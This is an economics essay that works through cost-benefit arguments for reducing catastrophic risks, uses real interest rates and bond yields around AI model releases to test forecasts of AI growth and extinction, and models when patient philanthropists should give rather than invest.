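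They consider global catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, whether or not anyone survives. Combining Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war gives a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade if the danger is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

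| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other pandemic defences | $176 billion |
| A network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and waterways | $122 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Steps to reduce nuclear risk | up to $10 billion |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |

The total is about $320 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They assume the package lowers the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the package would save an expected 181,500 American lives. Valuing each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. Discounting that for ten years at 7%, the highest rate that US guidance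 requires, leaves $646 billion, well above the $400 billion cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

Most of these choices make the package look worse than it probably is. With the department's central value of $11.8 million a life, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

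The estimated reduction in risk is the weak part of the argument. To defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many possible versions of the world, and they judge it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the number means but is not evidence for it. Under the cautious assumptions, the package would break even with a reduction of 0.06 points. That is about a thirtieth of the decade's risk if the risk is 1.85%, but more than half if it is closer to 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley also accept that the danger from AI and engineered pathogens may be concentrated in later decades.

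The pandemic measures can be justified on much weaker assumptions. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics of that size happen about once a century, cutting their yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. This argument doesn't apply to the AI measures, but they are cheap. On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000.

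Some critics doubt that arguing from cost-benefit analysis is a good political strategy. Civil servants may respond to a cost-benefit ratio, but it rarely excites voters or ministers, and many people who don't think of themselves as longtermists would still see the end of humanity as a special kind of loss. Shulman and Thornley leave some room for this view, since they would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. For example, refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation save too few present lives to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect the distant future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

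They also argue that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of what a longtermist could hope for, because each safety measure reduces the benefit of adding another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

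### Several catastrophes at once

The costs of reducing different risks also interact. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government can make the wrong spending decisions if it assesses each danger separately, even when the dangers are unrelated.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at some future date unless society prevents them, and γ is 2. If there were only one, people would give up 33% of their consumption, now and later, to prevent it. If they face both, they would give up 40% to prevent just one, because the other will leave them poorer and make their remaining consumption more valuable. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, which is less than the 80% they would give up if the two separate amounts were added together.

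Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Preventing either one alone is worthwhile, because doing so is worth 40% of consumption. But once society has paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of what people have left, which is less than it costs. Society should therefore prevent only one of them.

For the general rule, let w be the largest share of consumption that people would give up to prevent a catastrophe, and τ the share it would actually cost. Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility:

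B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

The benefits of preventing different catastrophes add together, while the costs multiply together, so each project makes the next harder to justify. If society is already preventing one catastrophe with benefit B₁, preventing a second with benefit B₂ and cost K₂ is worthwhile only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁.

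Choosing the best project first and then adding others can also fail to find the best combination. Suppose that preventing one large catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while preventing each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If only one can be prevented, it should be the large one. Preventing all three is better than preventing the large one alone, but preventing only the two smaller ones is best.

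Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to rough figures for seven dangers: a very deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Considered on its own, each was worth more to prevent than it cost. With γ at 2, society should prevent all of them except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With γ at 4, it should prevent climate catastrophe too, but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. A higher γ gives more weight to rare events that would do enormous damage.

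The rule matters for budgets as large as those in Jones's draft. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost only about 0.14% of American GDP a year, so judging its parts separately would do little harm. The ordinary test also works at any scale if γ is 1.

In Martin and Pindyck's model, other dangers make preventing a catastrophe more valuable, because those dangers will leave survivors poorer. But other extinction risks make prevention less valuable, and Jones would allow for them by discounting the future more heavily.

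### Why wealth drops out

Another reason to be careful about applying Martin and Pindyck's model to existential risk is that, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, it has no wealth effect. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own model, this effect eventually leads people to buy safety. Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes reduce consumption by a fixed fraction, and their utility function has no constant for the value of being alive. Making everyone k times richer therefore multiplies utility by k^(1−γ) both with and without the catastrophe, so k cancels out, and a rich society will give up the same share of its consumption as a poor one to avert the catastrophe.

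Including deaths doesn't change this. Martin and Pindyck's later model, in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), treats the value of a life as a fixed multiple of wealth, usually seven. With γ at 2, dying is then as bad as losing 87.5% of one's consumption, and an event that kills 5% of the population, roughly as the 1918 flu did, is as bad as a 26% fall in everybody's consumption. They find that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of its consumption permanently to end the threat of major pandemics. But because the multiple is fixed, a society ten times richer would still offer the same share. In Jones's formula, by contrast, the same tenfold increase would raise the value of a year of life from six years of consumption to 69.

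The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. Martin and Pindyck assume that the value of life rises by 1% when wealth rises by 1%. Studies that compare people with different incomes find a smaller rise, and studies over time find a larger one. Their model is suitable for choosing between dangers today, but it can't show whether growth will make the world safer, because it rules out by assumption the main way that could happen.

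Martin and Pindyck also show that the value of a statistical life works badly for large risks. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans would be worth about $3.4 quadrillion, roughly three times what the country would produce in 40 years at current GDP. One study they cite put the value of a statistical life at $8.4 million but found that people would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death, since nobody can pay more than they have.

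### Whether a donor should put extinction first

A donor who cares equally about all generations might ignore these budgets and put everything into preventing extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument in 1984 by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and have a long future.

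Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question whether the population would in fact recover. They imagine governments that care only about people alive today and divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same number of present lives. A donor who adds a little money should then compare dangers by

share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost

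For extinction, this ratio is 1. For a disaster that kills 10% of people, it is close to zero if the population soon recovers, but it is also 1 if the population stays 10% smaller permanently. Which of these happens depends on why people have children.

| Theory of family size | After a disaster kills half the population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Population stays half as large | 1 |
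| Barro–Becker | Population ends up less than half as large | above 1 |
| Malthusian | Population recovers | near 0 |

In the Barro–Becker model, which economists often use to study modern fertility, parents value children but must spend time and money raising them. After a disaster that spares buildings and machines, survivors have more capital each, so they become richer and their wages rise. Their extra wealth lets them afford more children, but their higher wages mean they lose more pay when they take time away from work. In Alexandrie and Eden's calculations, the second effect is larger if the disaster kills more than about 13% of people, and the ratio is highest for disasters that kill about 35%.

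In the Malthusian model, land and other resources limit the population, so the survivors of a catastrophe have more resources each and raise larger families until the population recovers. Only this model supports Parfit's assumption, but it fits modern history badly because birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen.

A disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion would leave wages and wealth per person unchanged. If a nuclear war destroyed half of each, for example, parents would have no economic reason to change the size of their families, so the population would stay half as large.

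The same reasoning applies to good deeds. Insecticide-treated bed nets save a life from malaria for about $5,000. World GDP per head is about $12,000, of which a third goes to the owners of capital. If capital returns 10% a year before depreciation, there is about $40,000 of it per person. A donor could therefore add one person to the world, with a full share of capital, for $45,000. If the Barro–Becker model holds forever and the future contains 10^24 people, every $100 spent this way creates about 275 billion future lives, more than 1,000 times an earlier estimate of 200 million lives per $100 spent on biosecurity.

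Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend the scheme, and they warn against taking the number literally. It holds only if the capital comes from money people would otherwise have consumed and the returns go to the people whose lives the nets saved. More importantly, today's pattern of family life would have to continue for as long as humanity lasts. Cloning, uploaded minds or a change in customs could break the link between today's population and the population in the distant future. Resource limits could also return if evolution favours people who want large families, or if machine labour expands until it runs short of land and energy. The largest imaginable populations probably occur in such futures, where saving a life today makes no difference to the final total. Even then, Alexandrie and Eden note, preventing the permanent loss of farmland could have a ratio of 1, because it would raise the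 limit.

A donor also can't choose where to give from the ratio alone, because governments don't divide their money as the model assumes. The United States will pay millions of dollars to save an American life, while bed nets save lives elsewhere for $5,000 each. A donor needs to know what each option costs as well as how long its effects last.

The thousandfold advantage disappears with a different cost estimate. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected 8 million present lives at $50,000 each, almost the same as the $45,000 for nets and capital. The true cost per life is higher because part of the risk they consider is not extinction. Ord gives nuclear war only about a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity's prospects this century. Their preferred estimate of a 0.5-point reduction would lower the $50,000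 figure to $10,000. If population eventually reaches resource limits, preventing extinction is better by a far wider margin, because saving people with nets would not increase the number of people in the distant future.

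## Checking forecasts of AI growth and extinction against interest rates

Jones's cutoffs and budgets depend on how fast AI could make the economy grow and how likely it is to kill everyone. People who lend money for 30 years have a stake in both questions, so interest rates might reflect what they expect. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using interest rates to test AI forecasts. The efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) is the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. Long-term rates were low at the time, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it.

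### Why hope and fear should both raise rates

A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save for then, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to. If enough people hold either belief, savings become scarce and borrowers have to offer higher rates.

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless. Faster growth would raise profits, but it would also raise interest rates, and higher rates lower the present value of those profits. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, the same three researchers argue that it isn't obvious whether transformative AI would raise or lower share prices.

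Under the Ramsey rule with γ at 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds one point to the real interest rate. If everyone came to expect 10% growth instead of 2%, the rate would rise by eight points, from 3% to 11% if pure time preference is 1%. With γ at 1.5, it would rise by 12 points. An extinction hazard of 8% a year would add eight points, the same as the extra growth when γ is 1.

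This example makes the test look more sensitive than it is, because it assumes that everybody is certain and that the boom starts at once. Suppose instead that growth stays at 2% for ten years and then either rises to 10% or doesn't. Investors who give the boom a probability p will value one unit of consumption in 30 years at

p × e^(−2.5) + (1 − p) × e^(−0.9)

If p is 20%, this comes to 0.342, which implies a 30-year real rate of 3.6%. The table gives the rate for other values of p, and for a chance of extinction within the 30 years.

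| Probability investors give to the event | 10% growth from year ten | Extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 8.3% | nobody lends |

Even a one-in-five chance of either event adds less than a percentage point to the interest rate. The bond is worth most if neither happens, so that possibility largely determines its price, just as the lower hazard determined the chance of long-run survival in the earlier example.

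Interest rates can therefore be evidence against a confident forecast of rapid growth or extinction, but they are almost useless for measuring moderate extinction risks. Raising the chance of extinction within 30 years from 2% to 5% changes the bond yield by only about 0.1 percentage points. Yet for Jones's planner with γ at 2, that increase in risk could determine whether AI is worth adopting at all.

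### Whether growth and real rates move together

The test needs evidence that real interest rates rise with expected growth. Earlier researchers usually estimated real rates by subtracting a guess about future inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper that grew out of the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used inflation-linked bonds instead. These bonds pay more as consumer prices rise, so their yields measure real rates directly.

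The study compared year-end yields in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia with economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher yields were followed by faster growth. But the sample is much smaller than it looks. American data begin in 1999 and the study stops in 2022, so the American 20-year comparison covers only bonds priced between 1999 and 2002, and their 20-year periods overlap almost completely.

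Chow and colleagues therefore added tests that don't require waiting decades for the outcome. One compares changes in professional forecasts of long-run growth with changes in real rates. Another uses bursts of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. They also estimated real rates from ordinary bonds, using 30 years of inflation forecasts from a survey that covers 89 countries. All of this evidence suggested a positive link between growth and real rates. A June 2026 revision of the paper again finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries.

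Several other studies have found a weak or negative relationship between expected growth and real interest rates. Most used short-term rates, which central banks largely control, or rougher measures of expected inflation, so Chow and colleagues have a reasonable answer to them. A harder problem is that many other things move real rates. Rachel and Smith, in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, found that slower expected growth contributed to a 4.5-point fall in real rates over recent decades, but that changes in people's willingness to save and invest mattered more.

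The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. None of the study's four countries with inflation-linked bonds averaged close to 10% growth over a decade, so the eight-point rise in the first example comes from the theory.

### What bonds did when AI companies released new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, look for a more direct link between AI and bond yields. In the July 2026 version, they study 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If faster AI progress makes investors expect a boom or a catastrophe, yields should rise when a model turns out better than expected.

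Interest rates fell around the releases of AI models. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. It usually began two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, to separate good news from bad. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The declines in yields were concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier.

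They used three methods to check whether chance could explain the pattern. In one, they replaced the release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In another, they kept the dates and shifted the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. For these two methods, the table gives the probability of changes at least as large as those observed if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested. The windows run for 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release.

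| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| AI forecast moved closer (17) | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| AI forecast moved away (13) | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The remaining method ranked the releases by how far the AI forecast moved and by how far yields moved. The larger the shift toward an earlier forecast date, the more yields tended to fall. If the two were unrelated, a link at least this strong would appear 0.3% of the time for the 15-day window and 44% of the time for the 30-day window.

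The result is fairly convincing for the shorter window and much weaker for the longer one. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, which could distort the result, but leaving out any single date makes little difference. Leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates does remove the statistical significance. The pattern also appears outside the original sample. An earlier version, described by MIT Sloan, used only 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024, and the good-news releases of 2025 fit the same pattern.

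In the simplest model, with γ at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Neither explanation is easy to believe. Over 30 releases, the first implies a total fall of 1.47 points, most of the 2% growth typical of rich countries. The second implies a total fall of 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance at least that high, which amounts to at least a 58% chance of extinction or unlimited abundance within 30 years.

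Andrews and Farboodi also found evidence that the second explanation isn't enough on its own. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect the price of one relative to the other. But long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones around releases, possibly because investors expected lower inflation.

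### How good news about AI could lower yields

Yields could fall even as investors expect faster growth if most of the gains go to a few people. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which the people who buy safe bonds miss out on the profits from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes its main result, that growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe bonds grows from 6% to more than 20%.

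But an earlier model by Maresca (2025) gives the opposite result. In it, each household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls afterwards. Households therefore compete to build up wealth before then, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. So unequal gains can raise or lower interest rates, depending on who buys bonds and what people will be able to do with their wealth.

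Another explanation, from Ricardo Caballero, is that AI enriches people who already save most of their income, and their savings push rates down. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US government default should fall when a good AI model comes out, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change.

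Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which the developer controls, and rose around releases of open models, which anybody can download and run. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though other differences between the companies could also explain the result.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. Their results suggest that AI news affects the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. But the results don't show what investors now expect, because yields could fall if investors expected either lower growth or faster growth with unequal gains.

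### Real yields in late 2026

Real rates are much higher than when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first proposed the test. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By 24 September 2026 it was about 2.95%, according to *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026). *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) gives the same figure for ten-year inflation-linked bonds on 3 December.

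The Ramsey rule would give a rate of 2.95% for ordinary 2% growth, with γ at 1 and a little pure time preference. That rate is hard to reconcile with a confident expectation of growth like that in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which reaches 15% in 2030.

The increase is more ambiguous because it may have had nothing to do with AI. If AI caused all of it, and investors gave AI no weight in 2022, the assumptions behind the first table would imply that investors now see a 42% chance of 10% growth starting in ten years.

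Many other things could explain a rise in interest rates. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that the American government was on course to borrow about 6% of GDP this year and that investors expected central banks to raise rates. AI companies are borrowing heavily too. By mid-August, firms such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Their demand for money to build data centres raises rates whether or not the lenders expect AI to transform the economy.

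Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that government debt, rather than AI, has been pushing up long-term interest rates. AI shares fell sharply in early November, but the interest rate that investors expected for the decade beginning in 2036 did not. Brooks argues that this rate should have fallen too if AI had been pushing up long-term rates. But one week is weak evidence, and a fall would have been hard to interpret because yields can also fall when investors seek safety. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields tumbled for this reason during an AI sell-off in October.

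Yields also move a lot from week to week. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%* (2026). That is more than twice the typical change around a model release, so we can't learn much from how yields change after a single AI announcement.

### Whether short timelines could leave rates low

The simplest reason low interest rates might not refute short AI timelines is that most investors haven't thought seriously about transformative AI. A few believers can't easily raise rates in the $32 trillion Treasury bond market, because they would need to borrow enormous sums and might lose money for years before other investors agreed with them. Chow and colleagues allowed from the start that investors might be wrong. In that case, they argued, people who know better can profit by betting that rates will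 rise, and donors can borrow cheaply to do good now. But they doubt such a large opportunity would go unnoticed for long.

A bet that real interest rates will rise pays when other investors change their minds, which could happen years before AI transforms anything. If the real rate rises by one percentage point, a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about a quarter of its value, and anyone who has bet against it makes money at once. The bet is less worthwhile if opinion shifts only in the last few months, as it might if AI improves very suddenly, because the winners would have little time to use the money before everyone is dead or so rich that it hardly matters.

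Uncertainty could also hold rates down. Suppose a worker thinks AI is equally likely to triple her consumption or halve it. She expects to consume 75% more on average, but with γ at 1 an extra dollar in that future is worth 17% more to her than a dollar today, so she saves more. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that uncertainty explained the fall in yields around releases, but their calculation treats the country as one average consumer, which leaves out the risk that particular workers will lose their jobs. Chow and colleagues accept that greater uncertainty can lower rates, but they show that their basic argument still holds in some models where people can't insure against such losses.

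Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth brings new goods as well as more of the old ones. If AI produces medicines that add decades to life, even people who expect to be rich may want to save for them. Chow and colleagues list new goods among the reasons their prediction could fail, along with short-sighted consumers and people getting used to high living standards.

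In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin defends a fairly modest version of the interest-rate test. He calls it "a simple gut check" on forecasts that growth will soon reach 10% or 30%, and says an expected rise to 5% would be hard to detect. He thinks AI companies' borrowing has probably raised rates already. He also considers a dramatic acceleration in growth quite possible in the long run, perhaps 20 years from now, so he doesn't treat low rates as evidence that it will never happen.

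Making money from a bet on higher interest rates wouldn't show that the AI forecast behind it was right. The rise in the 30-year real rate since 2022 is enough to cut the price of a single-payment 30-year bond by a third. People who bet on higher rates because they expected transformative AI have already made money, but they would have made just as much if government borrowing had caused the whole increase.

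## Deciding whether to give now or invest and give later

A donor who doesn't give today can invest the money and give more later. At a 5% return after inflation, £1,000 becomes about £131,000 in a century. Whether the larger gift does more good depends on how much a pound will achieve by then. A patient philanthropist is a donor with little or no pure time preference, who may therefore invest for a long time before giving.

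### The rule for a small donor

Take a donor who wants to raise other people's consumption and is too small to affect how much they receive overall. A pound given to someone who consumes c is worth c^(−γ), so if consumption grows at rate g, the value of a pound falls by γg a year. The donor also discounts later giving at a rate ρ. For a donor, ρ includes any pure time preference plus the yearly chance that the plan fails because humanity goes extinct, the fund loses its assets or its managers abandon its aims. A pound invested at a return r and given at time t is worth

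e^(rt) × e^(−ρt) × c(t)^(−γ)

This rises with time as long as

r > ρ + γg

The donor should invest while this condition holds and give when it stops. For other causes, replace γg with the rate at which a pound loses effectiveness for whatever reason.

The Ramsey rule explains why the condition might hold for a long time. If ordinary savers have pure time preference ρₘ and face an extinction hazard δ, the market return is ρₘ + δ + γg. The growth term appears on both sides of the donor's condition and cancels, which leaves

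ρₘ + δ > ρ

A donor should invest if they are more patient than the people whose saving sets the interest rate. Trammell makes this argument in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ …* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Suppose investments return 6% a year and the cost of making someone better off rises by 4% a year. The difference of two percentage points reflects savers' impatience, and a donor who doesn't share it can do about 2% more good by waiting a year. At that rate, the good a fund can do doubles every 35 years.

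Extinction risk also cancels out, because it raises the market return and the donor's discount rate equally. But this is true only if investors account for the risk. If they ignore it, as low bond yields might suggest, the return doesn't compensate the donor for the risk, and the donor should give sooner.

A patient buyer can cheaply acquire the right to use land in the distant future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so someone who buys a plot and sells such a lease gets the land from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of its price. This implies that investors discount future rents at an annual rate about 2.3 percentage points higher than the growth rate of rents.

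The amount of the market return that reflects impatience depends on γ and on which return the donor uses. The table subtracts γg from two possible returns, assuming 2% growth. The first is the yield on American inflation-linked bonds in late 2026, and the second is a rough figure for riskier investments.

| γ | Left over from a 2.95% return | Left over from a 5% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95% | 3.0% |
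| 1.25 | 0.45% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | −0.05% | 2.0% |
| 2 | −1.05% | 1.0% |

With safe bonds and γ at 1.5, a donor gains nothing by waiting. Riskier investments have higher average returns, which makes waiting more attractive, but part of those returns is compensation for the risk of losing money in bad times, when people most need help. Average stock market returns therefore overstate the case for waiting.

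Before Trammell, the economist Robin Hanson argued for saving over centuries, but on a simpler condition. By Trammell's account, Hanson's condition was that the interest rate be positive, or higher than the economic growth rate. A fund whose return exceeds growth owns a rising share of the world's wealth, which is what counts in a contest for political influence, but it can't necessarily do more good. If r is 3%, g is 2% and γ is 2, the fund outgrows the economy, but the value of a pound falls by 4% a year, so the donor should give now.

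Trammell tested the argument on an unfavourable case, in which poverty has disappeared and the only people left to help are investors in rich countries. After 279 years of 2% growth, they would be 250 times richer than such investors are today, but a fund earning 4.4% would be 165,000 times larger. Wiblin and colleagues report Trammell's calculation that giving the fund to these people would do slightly more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest now. The numbers fit a γ of about 1.2 if investors today consume about 90 times as much as the poorest. At the same return, a γ of 1.5 would lengthen the wait to about 500 years, and a γ of 2 to about 2,600. Trammell doesn't recommend using the money this way, but the example puts an upper limit on how long the cost of doing good can keep rising faster than the fund.

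### How much a sole funder should spend each year

A small donor should either invest everything or give everything, because their gifts are too small to change what the next pound achieves. A donor who pays for a whole cause has to spread spending out, because spending a large sum in one year has diminishing returns. Let x be yearly spending, and let γ now measure how quickly the value of extra spending on the cause falls.

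Postponing a pound until time t turns it into e^(rt) pounds, each worth e^(−ρt) × x(t)^(−γ). On the best schedule the donor can't gain by moving money between dates, so the product of these must stay constant. That requires spending to grow at (r − ρ)/γ a year. If the donor spends a constant fraction s of the fund each year, the fund grows at r − s, and spending grows with it. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

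s = r − (r − ρ)/γ

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* traces the result to Ramsey's 1928 work and this version to Trammell. The table uses a 5% return.

| γ | Donor with ρ of 0.1% | Donor with ρ of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 1.25 | 1.08% | 2.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.73% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 2.55% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 3.37% | 4.0% |

When γ is 1, each donor spends at the rate ρ, whatever the return. A higher return makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes the donor richer in the future, so an extra pound will matter less then, and the two effects cancel. When γ is above 1, the second effect is stronger, so a higher return means spending more now. If giving becomes less effective by some percentage each year, the donor should add that percentage to ρ.

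Early spending depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, the patient donor starts by spending a twentieth as much as the impatient donor and overtakes them after 158 years. If γ is 2, the patient donor starts at nearly three-quarters of the impatient donor's level and overtakes them after 33 years. So even a very patient sole funder should give away a substantial amount every year if γ is 2.

In the interview, Trammell estimated that the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, was spending about 5% of its assets a year. If γ is 1, that spending rate would be appropriate for a discount rate of 5%, which Trammell thought rather high. Trammell saw about a one-in-three chance of later deciding that the movement should have been saving less.

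### When an impatient donor funds the same cause

Most causes have several funders. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studies donors who fund the same public good but discount the future at different rates. Each donor has a fixed budget and chooses when to spend it, and the benefit at any moment depends on their combined spending.

A two-period example shows how a patient and an impatient donor affect each other. Each has £100 million, and money invested in the first period doubles by the second. With γ = 1, the patient donor wants to maximise log X₁ + log X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are total spending in each period. The impatient donor gives the second period half as much weight. If the patient donor controlled all £200 million, they would spend £100 million in the first period and £200 million in the second. The impatient donor would prefer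 to spend about £133 million in each.

When each donor controls only their own money, the impatient donor spends all of it now. The patient donor sees that the present already has its £100 million and saves everything, which grows to £200 million. This split is exactly what the patient donor wanted. If the patient donor had instead followed the impatient donor's preferred schedule, each period would have received £133 million.

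Now suppose that the impatient donor has £160 million and the patient donor £40 million. The patient donor's choice of timing doesn't affect total spending in either period, because the impatient donor can always adjust to reach the £133 million they want in each. If the patient donor saves the £40 million, the impatient donor spends £133 million now and saves £27 million. If the patient donor spends it now, the impatient donor spends £93 million and saves £67 million.

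A matching offer can solve this problem. The patient donor promises to add 75p to every pound that the impatient donor spends in the second period. The impatient donor then spends £107 million now and saves the rest, which grows to £107 million, and the match adds £80 million. This raises second-period spending from £133 million to £187 million, close to the patient donor's ideal. But the offer works only if the patient donor would withhold the money from the cause if the impatient donor didn't save. In the second period, a donor who cares about the cause will be tempted to give the money anyway.

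In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) found that a patient donor often does best by investing everything until they are rich enough to pay for such subsidies, which can bring about the whole schedule the donor prefers. Trammell concludes that under standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

### Why the impatient donor benefits from going first

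It makes no difference who chooses first in the two-period example, but it does when there is a third period. All spending here is measured by its value today, which leaves investment returns out of the calculation. The impatient donor has £120 million and gives the three periods weights of 1, ½ and ¼. The patient donor has £80 million and weights them equally.

| Who commits first | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
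|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | £100m | £50m | £50m |
| Impatient donor | £114m | £43m | £43m |

When the impatient donor commits first, they can take money out of the second period knowing that the patient donor will replace half of it from the third. This benefits the impatient donor, who cares little about the third period. The patient donor would like to refuse, but by then the money is gone and the later periods still need funding. Trammell calls this the less patient donor's "first-mover advantage".

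The outcome when both donors commit at once is also wasteful, because both would be better off if the three periods received £99 million, £52 million and £49 million. Neither can bring that about alone. In Trammell's full model, donors can keep responding to what the others have spent. Many outcomes are then possible, and some are efficient because a donor who breaks an informal agreement can expect the other to respond. The impatient donor still has an advantage.

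### How long to hold back, and what it gains

If the future is endless, even a rich impatient donor eventually runs down their fund, so a small patient donor can affect the outcome by waiting long enough. In the simplest versions of Trammell's model, the impatient donor pays for everything up to some date, and the patient donor does so afterwards.

If γ is 1 and both donors commit to their schedules at the start, the date is easy to find. Total spending grows at the return minus the impatient donor's discount rate before the handover, and at the return minus the patient donor's rate afterwards. Spending doesn't jump at the handover, because one of the donors would then want to move money across it. Making each donor's spending add up to their budget gives

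T = log(1 + (ρᵢ/ρₚ) × (Bᵢ/Bₚ))/ρᵢ

where B is a donor's budget, and i and p stand for impatient and patient. The table uses discount rates of 2.5% and 0.5%. The last column compares the value of saving a pound until the handover with the value of giving it today, as judged by the patient donor.

| Patient donor's share of all funds | Years before the patient donor gives | Value compared with giving today |
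|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 72 | 4.2 times |
| 10% | 153 | 21 times |
| 1% | 248 | 143 times |
| 0.1% | 341 | 910 times |

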